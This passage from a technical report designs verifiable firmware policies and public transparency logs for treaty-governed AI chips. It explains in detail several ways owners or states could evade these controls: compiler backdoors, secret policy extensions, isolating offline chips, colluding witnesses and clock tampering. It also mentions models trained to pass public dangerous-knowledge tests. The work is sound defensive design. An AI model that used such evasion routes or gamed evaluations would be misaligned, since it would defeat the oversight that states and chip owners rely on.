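4. Each party combines its result with a secret random number and sends the others a hash of the combination. Once everyone has sent one, they reveal their results and random numbers. This prevents a party that hasn't built anything from copying someone else's answer.
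5. If the results match, each approver signs the hash that its own machine produced.

The last step matters because the k-of-n check counts signatures but can't show whether each signer built the binary separately. If three approvers sign a hash that came from one government's machine, an attacker only has to compromise that machine. With three separate builds, the attacker has to make the same change to all three. A chip owner or a state without a key can also repeat the first three steps and compare its result with the signed hash.

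Debian, a large Linux distribution, already does part of this. When one of its official machines builds a package, it records the build environment in a file. Levsen presented a service that reads this file, recreates the environment, rebuilds the package and compares the result with what Debian distributes. He asked others to run their own copies, since otherwise everyone would have to trust his.

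The parties should also store copies of all the tools. A policy may expire after three months, but the code that counts operations could stay in use for years, and a state that joins the treaty later will want to check it too. By then, some of the software needed to rebuild it may no longer be available. In *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, had once confirmed as reproducible. Only 83% still compiled, and most of the others failed because software they needed had disappeared. Of those that compiled, 94% were still identical to the original.

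### Why honest builds differ

Ordinary compilation often fails this test because build tools put details of the machine or the time of the build into their output. The table lists the usual causes.

| Cause | How it changes the binary | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | A tool writes the current date and time into the file | Use a fixed date taken from the source |
| File order | A tool processes files in whatever order the disk lists them | Sort the names first |
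| Build paths | Debugging information includes the folder where the build took place | Use the same folder everywhere, or have the compiler substitute a fixed name |
| Parallelism | Several processor cores finish their jobs in a different order each time | Combine the results in a fixed order, or use one core |
| Random values | A tool adds a random serial number, or its output depends on memory addresses | Fix the random seed, or repair the tool |
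| Regional settings | The time zone or language affects dates and sorting | Set both in the build instructions |
| Embedded signatures | The file contains a signature that other builders have no key to make | Keep signatures in a separate file, or leave them out of the comparison |

The approvers' signatures don't interfere with comparing the rebuilt and signed binaries because they reach the chip as a separate list. A component inside the firmware might still carry the chip maker's signature. The parties can rebuild that component and compare everything except the signature, but only if the maker publishes the component's source.

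It is best to find these problems before a policy is urgent. For example, a tool called disorderfs varies the order in which a disk lists its files, so that a build which depends on that order fails in testing.

### Investigating a mismatch

When two parties get different hashes, an investigator can first build twice on the same machine. If the two results differ, the build itself is unstable. If they match each other but not another party's result, something differs between the machines, and the investigator can compare the lists of inputs and swap the inputs one at a time. A program called diffoscope unpacks both files layer by layer and shows the differences in readable form. In a policy binary, the difference might be a date in the header or an altered instruction where the program compares the tally with the ceiling.

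Most mismatches are innocent because so many routine behaviours of build tools cause them. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) cites a catalogue of 422 documented issues as of November 2023. Levsen's slide on common causes lists "timestamps" six times, then build paths and "all the rest", which it notes might include backdoors. But dates aren't always the main cause. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025), Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann traced only about 15% of failures in the Nix package collection to them.

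Most mismatches are harmless, so people may stop checking them closely. Nanni and colleagues inspected the diffoscope reports of 20 randomly chosen failures, plus 20 from older logs. Sampling is a sensible way to learn about common causes, but a sample this small would probably miss one sabotaged package among hundreds.

Treaty parties have only one file to check, so they can repair the build until the hashes match and withhold their signatures until then. Some researchers instead accept files that differ if a program can show that the differences don't matter. Two automated tools rebuilt popular packages from PyPI, the main public index of Python software, and only 15.4% of one tool's rebuilds and 19.1% of the other's were identical to the published files. According to Reproducible Builds, a third tool, which removes irrelevant differences by fixed logical rules, established equivalence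 for 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds whose source was equivalent. This is useful for an index with thousands of publishers who never agreed on a build process. But in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2010) considers it extremely difficult to show that a difference has no effect when an adversary may have put it there.

### Rates in large projects

Published rates measure different things, even for Debian alone. Levsen's service tests whether someone can reproduce the packages that Debian distributes. An older service, also run by Reproducible Builds, varies the build conditions to find weaknesses. In the table, "forky" is the Debian version now in development, and amd64 is the usual type of desktop and server processor.

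| Software | Date | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian forky, amd64 packages | 9 May 2026 | Rebuild matches the distributed package | 97.2% |
| Debian forky, packages for all processors | 9 May 2026 | Rebuild matches the distributed package | 98.3% |
| Debian forky on amd64, varied conditions | June 2026 | Builds match despite the changes | 95.4% |
| Nix, more than 80,000 packages | Reported February 2026 | Rebuild is identical | Over 90% |
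| Popular PyPI releases, two rebuilding tools | Reported July 2026 | Rebuild matches the published file | 15.4% and 19.1% |
| Docker images that build at all | Reported February 2026 | Rebuild is identical, without special configuration | 2.7% |

The Nix and Docker figures come from paper abstracts in the February report by Reproducible Builds (2026). Docker images bundle an application with the software it needs, and the people who build them seldom try to make them reproducible. Debian contributors have worked on reproducibility for over a decade and fixed thousands of related bugs. The gap suggests that reproducibility depends mainly on whether a project insists on it. Levsen goes further and calls full reproducibility "a political decision and nothing technical".

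In *bits from the release team*, Gevers (2026) announced that from 9 May 2026 Debian's software would keep new packages out of the next release if they can't be reproduced, and would also block existing packages that stop being reproducible. Gevers explained in a follow-up that maintainers can request exceptions.

Levsen's figure for security updates may be more relevant to a treaty, because approvers who had to repair a governed chip urgently would also have little time to investigate a mismatch. Among security updates for Debian's current stable version, only 82.7% of amd64 packages were reproducible, compared with 95.6% in the version's main collection. The failures came from 15 source packages, so the figure could easily change.

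There is less evidence for firmware. By July 2026, OpenWrt, which makes open-source software for routers, had a public page showing independent rebuilds of its firmware images. Levsen lists Trezor, a maker of devices that guard cryptocurrency keys, and coreboot, which produces the code that starts a computer, among the participating projects, but gives no reproducibility rates for them. A guarantee processor's firmware should be easier to reproduce than a whole operating system because it would be small and its designers could choose tools that support reproducible builds.

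### Thompson's compiler

Every party can follow the procedure correctly and still get a malicious binary. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson described a C compiler with two hidden traps. The first recognised the source of the Unix login program and added a secret way in. The second recognised the source of the compiler and added both traps to the new copy. Thompson could delete both traps from the source, because the compromised binary would put them back whenever someone used it to compile a new version of the compiler. Wheeler recounts that Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs, who never detected it, and that Thompson had also altered the tool that displays machine instructions to hide the change.

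A compiler could do the same to a policy by recognising the line that compares the tally with the ceiling and adding an exemption for one licence number. If five approvers used this compiler on five machines, they would all get the same hash and the same exemption. The procedure makes this more likely because it requires everyone to use an identical compiler.

An ordinary build tool other than a compiler can also carry a backdoor that copies itself in this way, as Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*.

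### Diverse double-compiling

Henry Spencer proposed a test for such traps in 1998, and Wheeler developed it in detail as diverse double-compiling. It uses a second compiler to check the first. Let $A$ be the suspect compiler's binary, $s_A$ its published source, and $T$ the second compiler, and let $c(s, X)$ be the binary that compiler $X$ produces from source $s$. In the simplest case, the developers claim they made $A$ by compiling $s_A$ with an earlier copy of $A$.

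1. The checker compiles $s_A$ with $A$ and confirms that the result is $A$ again. If it isn't, the build is not reproducible and the rest of the test can't work. A compromised compiler passes this step because its trap copies itself.
2. The checker compiles $s_A$ with $T$, which gives a new compiler $X = c(s_A, T)$. Its bytes will almost certainly differ from those of $A$, because $T$ translates the same source into different instructions. But if $s_A$ really is the source of $A$, the two compilers do the same thing.
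3. The checker uses $X$ to compile $s_A$ once more, which gives $Y = c(s_A, X)$.
4. The checker compares $Y$ with $A$, bit for bit.

If $A$ is honest, then $A$ and $X$ are two versions of one program. Given the same input, they should write the same file, so

$$c(s_A,\, c(s_A, T)) = A.$$

Now suppose that $A$ contains Thompson's traps. The checker never runs $A$ in steps 2 and 3, so $A$ can't insert them into $X$ or $Y$. $Y$ therefore lacks the traps and doesn't match $A$.

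Developers often build a new compiler with an older version or a different compiler. Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), extends the test to these cases. $T$ first compiles the source of this "parent" compiler, and the result then compiles $s_A$. Reviewers have to read the source of both compilers. The dissertation formally proves that, under its assumptions, a match means that the source and the binary correspond.

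The main assumption is that $T$ has no trap that would affect this test. It can be slow, and it can even contain malicious code aimed at something else. $T$ must also handle the language as $s_A$ uses it. When Wheeler used the popular compiler GCC to check a small one called tcc, GCC could not compile an early version of tcc until he removed some optimisation markers from the source. The compiler that $s_A$ describes must give the same output every time, and the checker must use the same settings and trust the machine that makes the comparison. If the files differ, either one of these assumptions is false or $A$ contains something that isn't in its source.

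A match doesn't show that the source is harmless. An attacker could add a trap to the source of one release, let people use that release to build the next one, and delete the trap from the source before the next one comes out. Wheeler calls this a "pop-up" attack and recommends repeating the test on every release.

The method suits rival governments because each can use its own $T$, and neither has to trust the other's. $T$ needs to compile only one program, and its speed hardly matters, so a government could write one from scratch. It could also keep $T$ secret, which would make it very hard for an attacker to prepare for the test. Wheeler suggests covering other build tools by treating all of them together, or even all the software on the machine, as $A$. The parties could do most of this before the first policy is ready and then repeat it only when they change their tools.

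### Starting from a seed of 357 bytes

Another way to get a trustworthy compiler is to build one up from a program small enough for a person to check every byte. GNU Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* announced in 2023 that the Guix operating system could do this, with more than 22,000 steps and packages tracing back to a single 357-byte program.

The program, hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits, ignores any comments, and writes the corresponding bytes. Its own source is a list of such digits with explanatory comments. Because each pair stands for exactly one byte of the binary, GNU Guix treats the binary itself as source. Starting with hex0, each tool builds a slightly more capable one, up to a simple C compiler called M2-Planet. M2-Planet helps build Mes, which includes a fuller C compiler, and the process then continues with conventional tools.

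Nobody has to trust a large compiler binary at the start of this chain, but reviewers have to read the source of every tool in it. The first program also needs a processor and usually an operating system, and either could interfere with it. A compiler built this way would make a good $T$ for Wheeler's test, so governments can use both methods. Laurent Huberdeau's pnut, a C compiler mentioned in the same February 2026 report, starts instead from readable source and any standard Unix shell. Several unrelated teams have written such shells, so a checker could repeat the process with each and compare the results.

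### Proving the compiler correct, or checking each build

A verified compiler comes with a mathematical proof that its output behaves as the source requires. By 2009, the developers of CompCert had proved this for a large subset of C, using the proof assistant Coq. Such a proof rules out ordinary bugs in the parts of the compiler it covers, whereas a reproducible build can't rule them out because everyone's compiler could have the same bug. However, the proof applies to CompCert's source, which still has to be compiled with tools that could contain Thompson's traps. Wheeler's dissertation suggests using a verified compiler as $T$ to check a faster compiler whose optimisations nobody has proved correct.

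Translation validation checks each build separately instead of verifying the compiler. A program converts the source and the binary into formulas, then uses a solver to search for an input on which the two produce different decisions. This is the semantic diff with the source as one policy and the binary as the other. If the compiler had added an exemption for one secret licence number, the solver could return that number. If the solver never finishes, the parties have no proof of equivalence and can refuse to sign.

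A simpler policy language makes this check easier for the solver, as it does when comparing two policies. Optimising compilers make it harder because they rearrange code so much that even harmless builds are hard to match with their source. The check also relies on an accurate mathematical description of the guarantee processor's instructions.

A newer idea would spare most parties the rebuild. Ron and Monperrus, whose abstract appears in the February report by Reproducible Builds, run the compiler inside a special virtual machine that produces both the binary and a cryptographic proof that a particular compiler made it from a particular source. A small state could check this proof without recreating the build environment. But the proof would be just as valid if the compiler contained Thompson's traps, so someone would still have to test the compiler.

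### Sending the policy as text

The parties could also avoid compiling policies. The chip would hold an interpreter, a program that reads the policy's text and carries it out, and the approvers would sign the text itself. Anyone could then read exactly what the chip had received. The solver's comparison of two versions would apply directly to the signed files.

Wheeler's dissertation objects that interpreted languages only move the attack to the interpreter, which has to exist as machine code. That objection is strong for a login program but weaker for chip policies if the interpreter rarely changes, because the parties could then concentrate on checking one binary, with separate rebuilds, diverse double-compiling and perhaps a proof. An attacker would have one chance to exploit compilation for each version of the interpreter, instead of one for each policy.

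A hidden fault in the interpreter would affect every policy it runs. A drafter who knew about the fault could trigger it with text that looks harmless, for instance by putting two conditions in an unusual order. Reviewers would not catch this by reading the policy, because its text would be correct under the language's formal definition. The parties can reduce this risk by having the chip accept only one standard layout for each policy, with conditions in a fixed order and no comments. The same rule should exclude invisible characters and non-Latin letters that resemble Latin ones, since these could make two different policies look identical.

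The code that counts operations would remain compiled, because it has to run continuously and quickly and an interpreter may be too slow for that. An interpreter could easily handle a decision made once an hour. An update to the counting code would therefore need the full rebuilding procedure even if the policy's text stayed the same. Attestation would have to cover the text as well as the firmware. Otherwise, two chips with the same firmware would produce the same statement even if one had a ceiling of $10^{26}$ operations and the other had no ceiling.

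## Recording every policy in a public registry

A party that has rebuilt a policy knows what is in that file, but it doesn't know whether the approvers have signed a different file for other chips. Aarne and Petrie describe one way this could happen. Suppose new evidence about risks persuades every approver to sign a stricter policy, but one of them also secretly signs an extension of the old policy and loads it onto chips in some of its own data centres. If a single signature is enough for an extension, those chips keep working under the old rules and can't detect that a newer policy exists.

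The parties could require every policy and extension to be entered in a public transparency log, an append-only record whose operator can't alter or remove entries without leaving evidence. Such logs already protect websites and software downloads. A chip could reject any policy that arrives without proof that it was logged.

### Proving that a signature doesn't exist

Anyone who finds the secret extension can prove that the approver signed it by showing the signature. An innocent approver has no similar way to prove that it didn't sign one, because a private key can sign any number of files and signing leaves no record in the key. Petrie and Aarne think the approver would need hardware evidence, but even with that evidence, it would have to convince its rivals that it had no other copies of the key.

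Aarne and Petrie suggest several remedies. The parties could require more signatures to extend a policy. With three approvers, requiring two signatures would stop one approver from cheating alone, but any two could then refuse to extend the policy and make demands of the third. Chips could also attest to the policy they are running, but a state might smuggle some chips to a secret data centre and claim they were lost in transit. Finally, each approver could keep its key inside a guarantee processor that numbers or dates everything it signs and won't sign two conflicting updates. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research, and a copy of the key kept outside the processor would defeat this safeguard.

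If chips reject every policy that isn't in the log, a secret signature is useless, so nobody has to prove that none exists. Numbering each approver's signatures also makes missing entries visible. If an approver's entries are numbered 41, 42 and 44, everyone can see that it signed something else and ask for number 43.

### The hash tree

Suppose the log has four entries, $e_1$ to $e_4$, each describing one policy or extension. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains:

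$$h_i = H(e_i), \qquad h_{12} = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4), \qquad r_4 = H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34})$$

Here $\|$ joins two strings end to end. Real logs also put one byte in front of entries and a different byte in front of pairs, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry. The last hash, $r_4$, is the root, and it depends on every entry. If someone changes one letter of $e_2$, then $h_2$, $h_{12}$ and the root all change. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries, and this signed summary is called a checkpoint.

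An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. For $e_3$, it consists of $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. The chip hashes the entry itself, computes

$$H\big(h_{12} \,\|\, H(H(e_3) \,\|\, h_4)\big),$$

and compares the result with the root in the checkpoint. To fake a proof for a missing entry, the operator would have to find two different inputs with the same hash, which isn't practical.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. A log with 1,048,576 entries, or $2^{20}$, needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes with SHA-256, compared with about 34 megabytes for a full list of the entries' hashes. A log of policies may never get that big, since at one entry a day it would take about 2,870 years. Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, wants policies to be updatable perhaps every ten minutes, so that governments can respond to an AI emergency. Even at that rate, the log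 would take about 20 years to reach a million entries.

### Proving that nothing has disappeared

An inclusion proof covers a single checkpoint, so the operator could delete an entry the next day and sign a new root without it. A consistency proof rules this out by showing that a later checkpoint contains every entry in an earlier one, in the same order.

Suppose two more policies arrive. The operator combines their hashes into $h_{56}$, and the new root is

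$$r_6 = H(r_4 \,\|\, h_{56}).$$

Anyone who kept the old root $r_4$ needs only $h_{56}$ to check the new one. If the operator had altered $e_2$ in the meantime, it couldn't find any value of $h_{56}$ that satisfied the equation. The proof needs a few more hashes when the old number of entries isn't a power of two, but it stays about as short as an inclusion proof.

### Monitors and witnesses

These proofs show that an entry is in the log but not that the policy is acceptable. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* compares a log to a shop's security cameras, which record a theft but don't stop it unless someone is watching. A log therefore needs monitors, who read every new entry. A monitor of chip policies could rebuild the binary, repeat the semantic diff, and raise an alarm about an unannounced extension. Governments, chip owners and independent researchers could do this without permission.

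Monitors and chips must also receive the same log. A dishonest operator could equivocate, which means showing different versions of a record to different parties. It could give certain chips a log that includes the secret extension and give the monitors one that leaves it out. Each log would pass all the tests above.

Independent witnesses make this much harder. A witness is a service that adds its own signature, or cosignature, to a checkpoint after comparing it with the last one it cosigned. *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a public specification, requires the operator to send the witness a new checkpoint and a consistency proof. The witness checks the operator's signature, confirms that the proof starts from the last checkpoint it cosigned, and verifies the proof. If the number of entries hasn't changed, the root must still be the same. The witness then stores the new checkpoint and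 returns a cosignature. It must compare the new checkpoint with the stored one and save the new one in a single uninterrupted step. Otherwise, two overlapping requests could cause it to overwrite a newer checkpoint with an older one.

A witness needs very little storage because it keeps only the latest checkpoint of each log. Some witnesses run on small dedicated devices. *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes how Valsorda added a log and witnesses to an online directory of encryption keys in fewer than 500 lines of code. Three public witnesses serve that directory, and waiting for their cosignatures takes less than a second.

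According to the companion specification *tlog cosignature*, a cosignature means that, at a certain time, the largest consistent version of the log the witness had seen had the cosigned root. The witness hasn't read the policies and can't rule out that a conflicting version of the log exists elsewhere. It has, in effect, promised only not to cosign conflicting versions itself. A treaty could also ask witnesses to examine policies and withhold cosignatures from bad ones, but that would make them extra approvers.

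### What a chip would check

The approvers should sign the whole log entry instead of just the binary's hash, so that nobody can attach their signatures to different dates. A chip that receives a new policy would then do the following:

1. It hashes the binary and compares the result with the hash in the entry.
2. It checks that at least k approvers have signed the entry.
3. It uses the inclusion proof to confirm that the entry is under the root in the checkpoint.
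4. It checks the operator's signature on the checkpoint and counts the valid cosignatures from witnesses it recognises.
5. It uses a consistency proof to confirm that the checkpoint extends the last one it accepted.
6. It checks the entry's dates and version number.

If any step fails, the chip keeps its current policy until that policy expires. The proofs and signatures add little to the update's size. In the format that *tlog cosignature* describes, each cosignature takes 72 bytes, so seven take 504. Petrie and Aarne want signatures that quantum computers can't break, which are longer. Seven signatures made with ML-DSA-44, the scheme the witness protocol now recommends, take about 17 kilobytes, which is still a trivial amount to carry into a data centre.

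### Chips kept offline

A chip can make all these checks without a network connection, because the proofs and cosignatures come with the policy. Dalrymple requires flexHEG to work offline. He suggests a data diode, a link that physically lets data flow in but not out, so that the chip can receive frequent updates without creating a channel for surveillance.

An offline chip can't easily check whether an entry is the latest one. Valsorda notes that an inclusion proof shows only that an entry is in the log. Instead of extending the old policy secretly, a state could therefore log the extension publicly and give it to its offline chips, which would accept it because they hadn't received the stricter policy. The other parties would find out at once, but the chips would keep running.

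A policy log is small enough for the chip to read in full. At one entry a month and one kilobyte each, a year of entries takes 12 kilobytes. The owner would supply every entry since the last checkpoint the chip accepted, and the chip would recompute the new root to check that none was missing. It would then find the stricter policy and could refuse the extension. The chip also has to reject old checkpoints, since an owner could otherwise hide the stricter policy by presenting the last checkpoint before it. The chip can use the witnesses' timestamps to do this if it has a clock that the owner can't turn back.

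Those timestamps can't mark the start of a policy's lifetime. In *Temporal guarantees of Sigsum proofs*, Giulio, a user of another log system, asks whether a proof can establish when an entry was made, and points out that anyone can request a new proof of an old entry with a newer timestamp. If a chip counted three months from the date on the proof, an owner could keep a policy valid indefinitely by fetching a new proof each quarter. The expiry date therefore has to be in the entry that the approvers signed.

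### How equivocation could still succeed

The number of cosignatures that chips and monitors require determines how many witnesses have to collude. Valsorda describes a log with ten witnesses whose users accept any three cosignatures. The operator could show those users one version of the log and get the other seven witnesses to cosign another. Monitors therefore need at least eight cosignatures, because any group of eight witnesses overlaps with any group of three.

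If there are $n$ witnesses, and both chips and monitors require $q$ cosignatures, any two such groups share at least $2q - n$ members. All the shared members would have to cosign both versions, so that is the number of dishonest witnesses an attacker needs. But $n - q + 1$ witnesses can stop every update by refusing to cosign. For nine witnesses, the figures are:

| Cosignatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed to maintain two versions | Refusals needed to stop all updates |
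|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 7 | 2 |

The last column matters more for chips than for websites, because chips may lock down when their policies expire. Suppose two rival blocs run three witnesses each and neutral states run another three. If chips require six cosignatures, either bloc can maintain two versions of the registry without help. If chips require seven, a bloc needs two neutral accomplices to maintain two versions, but it can stop all updates by itself. If each bloc runs two witnesses, neutral states run five, and chips require six cosignatures, neither bloc can do either alone. This would also give a useful job to small states that have no vote on policies.

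Suppose enough witnesses collude, and some chips install an extension from a false version of the log. Those chips then store a false checkpoint and can't accept the real log's next policy, because no consistency proof connects that checkpoint to the real log. The attacker has to keep them on the false version permanently and obtain new dishonest cosignatures for every policy they install. If an inspector reads the checkpoint from one of these chips, perhaps as part of an attestation, and compares it with the public one, the fraud is obvious. Transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* points out that the signature on each root makes misbehaviour undeniable. The two checkpoints also identify every witness that cosigned both versions.

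An inspector must first reach the chip, and chips in a secret data centre may never show their checkpoints to anyone outside. The witness protocol also doesn't yet define how monitors should get enough cosignatures to be sure that they see the same version of the log as its users, or that the operator isn't showing them an old one. Its text marks the mechanism as still under discussion.

An owner can also isolate a chip without help from witnesses by withholding new policies. The chip then keeps its current policy, but only until that policy expires. If policies last three months, isolation gains the owner at most three months, unless the owner can also tamper with the clock.

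An overview by A-SIT, an Austrian centre for IT security, also covers two alternatives to witnesses: blockchains, and gossip, in which users of a log exchange the checkpoints they have seen. Gossip suits inspectors who can visit several data centres, but a chip on an isolated network can't exchange checkpoints with users outside it.

### Certificate Transparency

The oldest large system of this kind protects website certificates. A certificate is a signed statement by a certification authority that a particular key belongs to a particular site. In 2011, attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. This led to Certificate Transparency, in which authorities submit certificates to public logs. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling write in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that they intend browsers and other programs to eventually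 refuse unlogged certificates, which would force authorities to log every certificate they issue.

Public logs of web certificates have exposed mistakes. In September 2015, Google checked the logs and found a google.com certificate that Symantec had issued for testing, without permission, days earlier.

A later case went much less well. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes twelve certificates that the Croatian authority Fina issued for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that looks up website addresses. The first dates from February 2024, but the first warning came in a post on the website Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare's staff then misjudged two reports before acting on a third. Three of the certificates had still not been revoked. Fina said it had issued all twelve for internal tests, and Cloudflare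 found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

The evidence had been public for more than 18 months, long enough for six successive policies with three-month lifetimes to expire. Red Hot Cyber's *Rogue TLS certificates discovered for Cloudflare’s DNS service 1.1.1.1* (2025) lists the failures in Cloudflare's monitoring. Cloudflare's alerts didn't work for numeric addresses, it had too many certificates to review by hand, and it had left alerts off for some domains because there were so many of them, as iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS* also reports. A policy log would have far fewer entries, so volume shouldn't be a problem. But the parties would still need to name the people responsible for reading each entry, because Cloudflare missed these certificates despite having the expertise and a strong interest in finding them.

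The case also shows why the chip itself must require proof that a policy has been logged. Most modern browsers reject unlogged certificates, but most programs that look up website addresses don't. The certificates were discovered only because Fina had submitted them to the logs anyway. Browsers also usually accept a log's signed promise to add a certificate, whereas Valsorda's system requires an inclusion proof, which shows that the entry is already in the log. A chip should also require an inclusion proof, since a log's operator can break its promise.

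Logs can fail by accident too. In 2021, a single flipped bit corrupted an entry in DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log, and the entries no longer matched the root that the operator had signed. The operator couldn't repair this without breaking consistency, so the log had to stop accepting certificates. Websites used other logs instead. A treaty should have at least two logs so that one faulty memory chip can't prevent every governed chip from getting a new policy.

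### Logs for software

Google runs the Go checksum database, which records the hash of each published version of a Go software module. When a developer downloads a module, the `go` command checks the module's inclusion proof, so module authors don't need to manage keys and developers don't need to do anything extra. Valsorda mentions two outside services that monitor the database.

Go's checksum database ensures that everyone gets the same file, even if the file is malicious. In 2021, an attacker published a backdoored module with a name similar to that of a popular database package, and Google's servers stored a copy. The attacker then replaced the version on GitHub with a clean one, so anyone who looked there saw harmless code while the `go` command kept delivering the backdoor. The security company Socket reported it in February 2025. The checksum database had held the correct hash for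 the backdoored file throughout. Comparing the logged file with the public source would have exposed the swap, and monitors of a policy log would make that comparison whenever they rebuilt a binary.

Sigstore, an open-source project, logs signatures on software packages, including signatures that automated build systems make. In December 2024, attackers tampered with the build process of Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision. The first malicious versions carried valid Sigstore records because the project's real build system had produced them. The records didn't stop anyone from installing the packages, but they helped investigators work out that the attackers had got in through the build, not the source code. The attack is another reason for a treaty's approvers to build each binary separately.

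Apple keeps a public log of the software for Private Cloud Compute, its servers for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. A phone sends its request only to a server that can attest to running software in the log. This is the closest existing system to a chip that refuses unlogged policies, but the phone's owner benefits from the check, whereas the owner of a governed chip may want to defeat it. Google keeps a similar log of system software for its Pixel phones, but owners have to compare their phones with the log themselves, and few are likely to bother. Neither log is known to have exposed an unauthorised version. That could mean that nobody has tried to install one, or that the logs deter attempts, but it isn't evidence that monitors would notice one.

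### What an entry should contain

Valsorda calls the design of the entry the most important part of setting up a log. Monitors have to be able to find everything they need, but nobody can delete an entry that turns out to contain something harmful. An entry for a chip policy could have these fields:

| Field | Contents | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Type and predecessor | New policy, parameter change or extension, and the number of the entry it replaces or extends | Chips and monitors |
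| Scope | The chips to which it applies | Chips and monitors |
| Source | Hash of the agreed source archive | Anyone with the archive |
| Binary | Hash of the file that chips install | Chips, and anyone who rebuilds it |
| Build recipe | Hashes of the compiler and other tools, with exact commands | Anyone who rebuilds it |
| Semantic diff | The solver queries, their results and any added assumptions | Anyone with a solver |
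| Signers | The approvers' signatures, and any change to who may sign next | Chips and monitors |
| Dates | When the policy takes effect and when it expires | Chips and monitors |
| Confidential parts | Hash of each part, its purpose and its release date | Named inspectors, then everyone |

Google's *Transparent Logging* suggests a predecessor field for software updates that contain only the changes from an earlier version. This field is even more useful for policies. An extension of entry 12 is suspicious if entry 13 has already replaced entry 12, and a monitor can detect such cases automatically. Approvers could still sign one binary for general release and another for their domestic data centres, but the scope field would require them to disclose this publicly.

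A chip can't judge whether the semantic diff is accurate, but the approvers sign the entry, which permanently ties their names to the diff. A drafter who described a policy as "adds a small-cluster exemption" and left out six new kinds of refusal would find it harder to deny the omission later.

The log should store only hashes of the source and binary. Sigsum, a log design built around witnesses, stores as little extra information as possible so that nobody can fill the log with unwanted material. Valsorda replaced even short encryption keys with hashes for this reason. But a hash is useless if the file disappears, and Valsorda warns that an operator that loses a file looks exactly like one that is hiding it. Several rival parties should therefore confirm that they hold complete copies of the source and binary before the approvers sign.

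### Confidential parts of a policy

Under Dalrymple's conditions for flexHEG, the governing authority may stop certain computations, but the owner has to be able to trust that the hardware will do so only under openly disclosed policies. There should be no "secret lever" for shutting down an owner's operations. Policies therefore have to be largely public, though they may include confidential data for evaluations.

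This exception is useful for a policy that requires a developer to test a large model for dangerous knowledge before using it. If the questions were public, the developer could train the model to pass them, and some questions might help someone build a weapon. The log entry can contain a hash of the questions instead. All chips then have to use the same questions, and nobody can swap them later without a new entry. The drafter should add a long random number before hashing, because outsiders could otherwise guess the contents of a short file and check each guess against the hash.

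Confidential tests can still become a secret lever. Let $S$ mean that a model passes the tests, and suppose the policy is

$$\text{refuse} \iff T > 10^{25} \,\land\, \lnot S.$$

Reviewers who can't see the tests can leave $S$ open and use the solver to confirm that no workload below $10^{25}$ operations could be refused, whatever the tests contain. Above that level, whoever writes the tests can stop every model by including a question that none can answer, or stop one company's models by including a question chosen to make them fail. Inspectors from rival states should therefore see the questions before the approvers sign, and the parties could publish the questions after retiring them.

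Publishing the source of a security fix can show owners how to exploit the flaw it repairs, and they may have until the old policy expires to do it. The approvers could log the hashes immediately and release the source once every chip is required to have the fix, but until then owners would be running code they couldn't examine. Setting an early, fixed release date in the registry entry would at least prevent approvers from keeping policies secret indefinitely by calling them security fixes.

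The secret workload classifiers that Petrie and Aarne suggest are the hardest case. They would have to reach the chip encrypted, since the owner handles the file. A log can show that all chips received the same classifier and when it changed, but outsiders couldn't rebuild it or find out what it stops. Publishing a classifier after it is retired would help owners investigate past refusals, but it would also teach evaders something about its successor. A secret classifier that can halt workloads by itself seems hard to reconcile with Dalrymple's condition. One that can only flag a workload for inspection, under public rules about what happens next, comes much closer to meeting it.

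## How treaty parties review a policy before signing it

People who design systems of signed rules have described signing in detail but written much less about the review that should come before it. *Governable AI* (2025), which proposes a separate component to enforce rules on an AI system, lists ten steps for updating those rules. The signer first plugs a hardware key into a terminal, and the other nine steps cover hashing, signing and checking the signature. The proposal also lets M of N people authorise a rule, as in a parliamentary vote, but the steps don't include anything like the debate a parliament normally holds before voting.

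Two other proposals from 2025 come closer to addressing policy review. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, recommends that several parties approve any enforcement action. It also points out that a state could verify a training limit perfectly and still need a separate analysis to know whether the limit addresses the danger it was worried about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes firmware that permits only approved functions, for example by blocking training spread across more than 16 chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a related idea, approving every workload individually, is two to five years away, and warn that the verifier may need substantial access to the developer's algorithms. Reviewing a policy requires less access,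 because reviewers can read the policy without seeing anyone's workloads.

### From draft to signature

Before the draft arrives, a party should have its standing checks, test cases, and a current inventory of governed chips by type and country ready. The review could then run in this order.

| Step | Who does it | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the draft | A registry office in each capital | Hash of the source archive, time of arrival, the drafter's stated purpose |
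| 2. Sort the changes into parameters, policy text, counting code and list of signers | Lead reviewer | Signed list of the parts that changed |
| 3. Run the semantic diff and the standing checks | Analysts with a solver | Queries, assumptions and results |
| 4. Read the code that the solver can't cover | Engineers from at least two parties | Questions to the drafter and the written answers |
| 5. Run the draft on every type of governed chip | A test laboratory | Inputs, decisions, speed, and everything the chip sent out |
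| 6. Estimate who loses computing capacity | Analysts with the inventory | Loss for each state |
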